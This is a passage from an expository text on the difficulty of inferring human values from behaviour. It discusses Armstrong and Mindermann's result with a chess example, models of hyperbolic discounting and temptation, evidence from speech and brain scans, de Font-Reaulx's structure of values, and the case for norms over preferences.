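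Armstrong and Mindermann find that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does not rule out the strange pairs, even though it seems needlessly complicated to say that Ana wants to lose and does everything backwards. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program.

Suppose the shortest program that gives Ana's move in every position takes 100,000 bits. Any compatible pair becomes such a program once we add a brief instruction to run the planner on the reward function, so no pair can be much shorter than 100,000 bits. The pair in which she wants nothing consists of the 100,000-bit program plus a reward function that is always zero, so it is almost as short as a pair can be. So are the pair in which she wants exactly the moves she makes and the pair in which she wants to avoid them.

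The goal of winning explains thousands of her moves, which makes her behaviour much easier to describe. But this doesn't make "she wants to win" a simpler explanation than the pair in which she wants nothing, because the shortest program for her moves can use the same shortcut. It may contain a routine that searches for checkmate and overlooks some knights. The pair in which she wants nothing contains this whole program, so the shortcut simplifies it just as much. In that pair, the search for checkmate is part of how she chooses instead of what she wants.

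Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is longer than these, because it would have to specify how far each of Ana's actions falls short of what she wants. In the social security experiment, for example, it would have to specify how much of each price was due to bias and why the bias was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such judgements vary between cultures, and even within one person from day to day, so the behaviour alone probably doesn't determine them.

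The reversed pair alone is enough to cause trouble. Changing "wants to win" to "wants to lose" and reversing the planner adds only a few bits, so a machine can't use simplicity to choose between the two pairs. If it accepts the original, it will warn Ana about the knight next time, but if it accepts the reversed pair, it will help her lose sooner.

A technical loophole is that someone could design a programming language in which the reasonable pair takes a single bit, but they would already need to know which pair was reasonable.

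The counting argument is therefore less useful to a machine than it first appears. Ana's behaviour has a compact source, but that source includes both her values and her mistakes. This is again the gap between the weak and the strong reading.

Reward models face a version of the same problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who compare two options without giving them full attention and who lean towards one by default. Suppose Ana chooses A over B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of one point. A may be one point better, or it may be four points better while she gives the difference only a quarter of her attention. A may also be one point worse, if her default adds two points in its favour. The paper proves that comparisons alone can't separate these explanations, so more comparisons or a larger network won't help.

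### Assumptions about mistakes

People can tell mistakes from intended actions. Luis knows, for example, that Ana didn't mean to lose her queen. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they tend to make, and that these assumptions can't have come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and think a few simple ones might be enough for a machine to infer the rest.

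Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already built some assumptions of this kind into a program. The program allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a way of valuing the future that makes people change their minds as a reward comes closer. In a simple version, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, since the $110 counts for only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they count for about $3.44 and $3.23, and then switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

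In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person walks around a small town choosing where to eat. Over three trips, she goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A program that allows only for random error infers that she prefers doughnuts. But on her way to the café, she took a longer route that avoided the doughnut shop. Their program allows for the possibility that she was avoiding temptation, and it gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café.

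Fifty people saw the same three trips, and 54% also thought that she preferred the café. Their agreement with the program is encouraging, but 27 out of 50 could easily be the result of guessing. The clearer finding came from explanations of single trips. When shown someone who was known to like the café but stopped for doughnuts on the way, people rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible reason.

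This method works only if the program has the right list of errors. It can recognize temptation because its designers included a description of temptation. It also treats the person's undiscounted preference as her real one. Someone who thinks she really wants doughnuts and only feels guilty about them would disagree, and no record of her walks could show whether she is right.

Even with a correct account of the error, an AI may be unable to work out from people's behaviour what they want. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically generally doesn't reveal enough about their preferences to identify the best course of action for them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related point about people who plan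 well. Their behaviour shows only how much better one action is than another, counting all later effects, and not which parts of the outcome they valued. Economists and AI researchers both add assumptions to narrow down what those preferences could be, though they choose different ones.

### What Ana says and what her brain does

Ana could tell the machine that she wanted to win. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) explains why this can reveal what her records alone can't. Suppose two possible Anas would leave the same records but want different things done. Any method that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time about one of them, however long the records are. The machine could tell them apart using a reliable statement of what she wants, or an experiment that makes them behave differently.

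Ana's words are evidence of what she wants only if they are reliable. Talking is also behaviour, and the reversed Ana, who does everything backwards, would say that she wanted to win. The machine therefore has to assume that Ana generally means what she says. This is a normative assumption, but it is simple and most people accept it. It doesn't require her to describe her preferences fully, which the experiment with lotteries suggests she would do badly. She only has to say something like "I didn't see the knight" to explain her mistake with the queen.

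Her brain could provide another kind of evidence. The pairs in the chess example produce the same moves, but a brain that searches for checkmate and overlooks a knight works differently from one that searches for ways to lose and then reverses the result. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns behaviour, so it doesn't show that these brains would look alike inside. A scan might reveal a search for winning moves and a strong reaction when the knight takes the queen. Such evidence narrows the choice of planner, but it doesn't identify her values or mistakes. Someone would still have to argue that the search serves a goal and that the reaction is disappointment.

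*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, by the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. If the machine already knows that Ben hates anchovies, it can infer that he made a mistake.

De Font-Reaulx is more concerned with values people never get a chance to show. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He can infer this from other things the cousin presumably wants, such as staying healthy. People value many things because they expect them to lead to other things they value, so an AI could infer some values from others without first seeing behaviour that reveals them.

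He gives a formula for this. The value of an outcome is its value for its own sake, plus the value of each other outcome multiplied by how much the first changes its probability. Suppose having flu is worth −100 points to Ana, and she believes a vaccination would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. If she is indifferent to the injection itself, she values the vaccination at 0.15 × 100 = 15 points. If she were already immune, its value would be zero.

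A few basic values and a model of the world determine the value of countless other things, so together they provide the kind of compact procedure that the counting argument requires. This procedure also handles new cases better than copying past choices does. For example, a machine that had learned why Ana wants dry weather in late summer could infer that she wants rain in spring.

But the structure doesn't rule out the reversed pair. If every basic value changes sign, the formula changes the sign of every other value, and they all remain consistent. Ana would then value flu at 100 points and the vaccination at −15, and a reversed planner would still send her to the clinic. De Font-Reaulx makes the normative assumption that people act to get what they want. Given that assumption, his structure lets an AI learn much more from the same evidence.

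### Norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues for changing what an AI tries to learn. It objects to an approach it calls *preferentist*, which treats people as roughly maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences and makes those preferences the target for AI. The paper argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that in doing so they may not find a way to weigh one value against another.

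If that is right, a ranking leaves out most of what matters. Suppose Ana prefers keeping the farm to selling it. She may be loyal to her parents, attached to the fields or afraid of change. The ranking is the same in each case, but a machine that knew the reason could tell her when it no longer applied. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept Armstrong and Mindermann's result as a further difficulty in inferring preferences from behaviour. They also note that preferences change over time and differ between contexts, so a machine with broad responsibilities would have no fixed target.

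They propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its norms. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant, instead of bringing about the future its user ranks highest. A system that kept the accounts for Ana's farm would have to be honest, protect her privacy and ask before selling anything, but it would not need to know how she compares two complete futures.

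Norms also require Ana to remember less. When she and the other parties discuss ten proposals for the accounting system, each of them has to rank only those ten, and 22 bits are enough to store any such ranking.

The norms, like Bostrom's motivation system, have to be rules instead of a lookup table, and the experiments with constitutions show how much can depend on who applies the rules. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also applies if the machine has to learn the norms by watching people, since people break norms as well as follow them. Written and negotiated norms give the machine a firmer starting point.

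Russell wrote before Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, but his account contains a defence of preferences against their criticism. He counts everything a person cares about as a preference, including loyalty, fairness and how a result comes about. People construct their preferences from such values, which explains where preferences come from but doesn't show that a machine should ignore them. He also accepts much of the criticism, agreeing that preferences change, that people act against them, and that a machine has to understand how people think. He would use requests, permissions and social structures as evidence, as well as choices, so his machine would treat norms as signs of what people want.

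Norms need some justification too. When Ana and her neighbours negotiate, they will judge each proposal partly by what they expect it to lead to, so the norms they agree on still depend on their preferences about the future. A role can also produce bad results when circumstances change. An accounting system that may never sell anything without asking Ana would let the hay rot if she were in hospital and out of reach. Somebody would have to decide whether to override the norm, and would naturally ask what Ana would have preferred.
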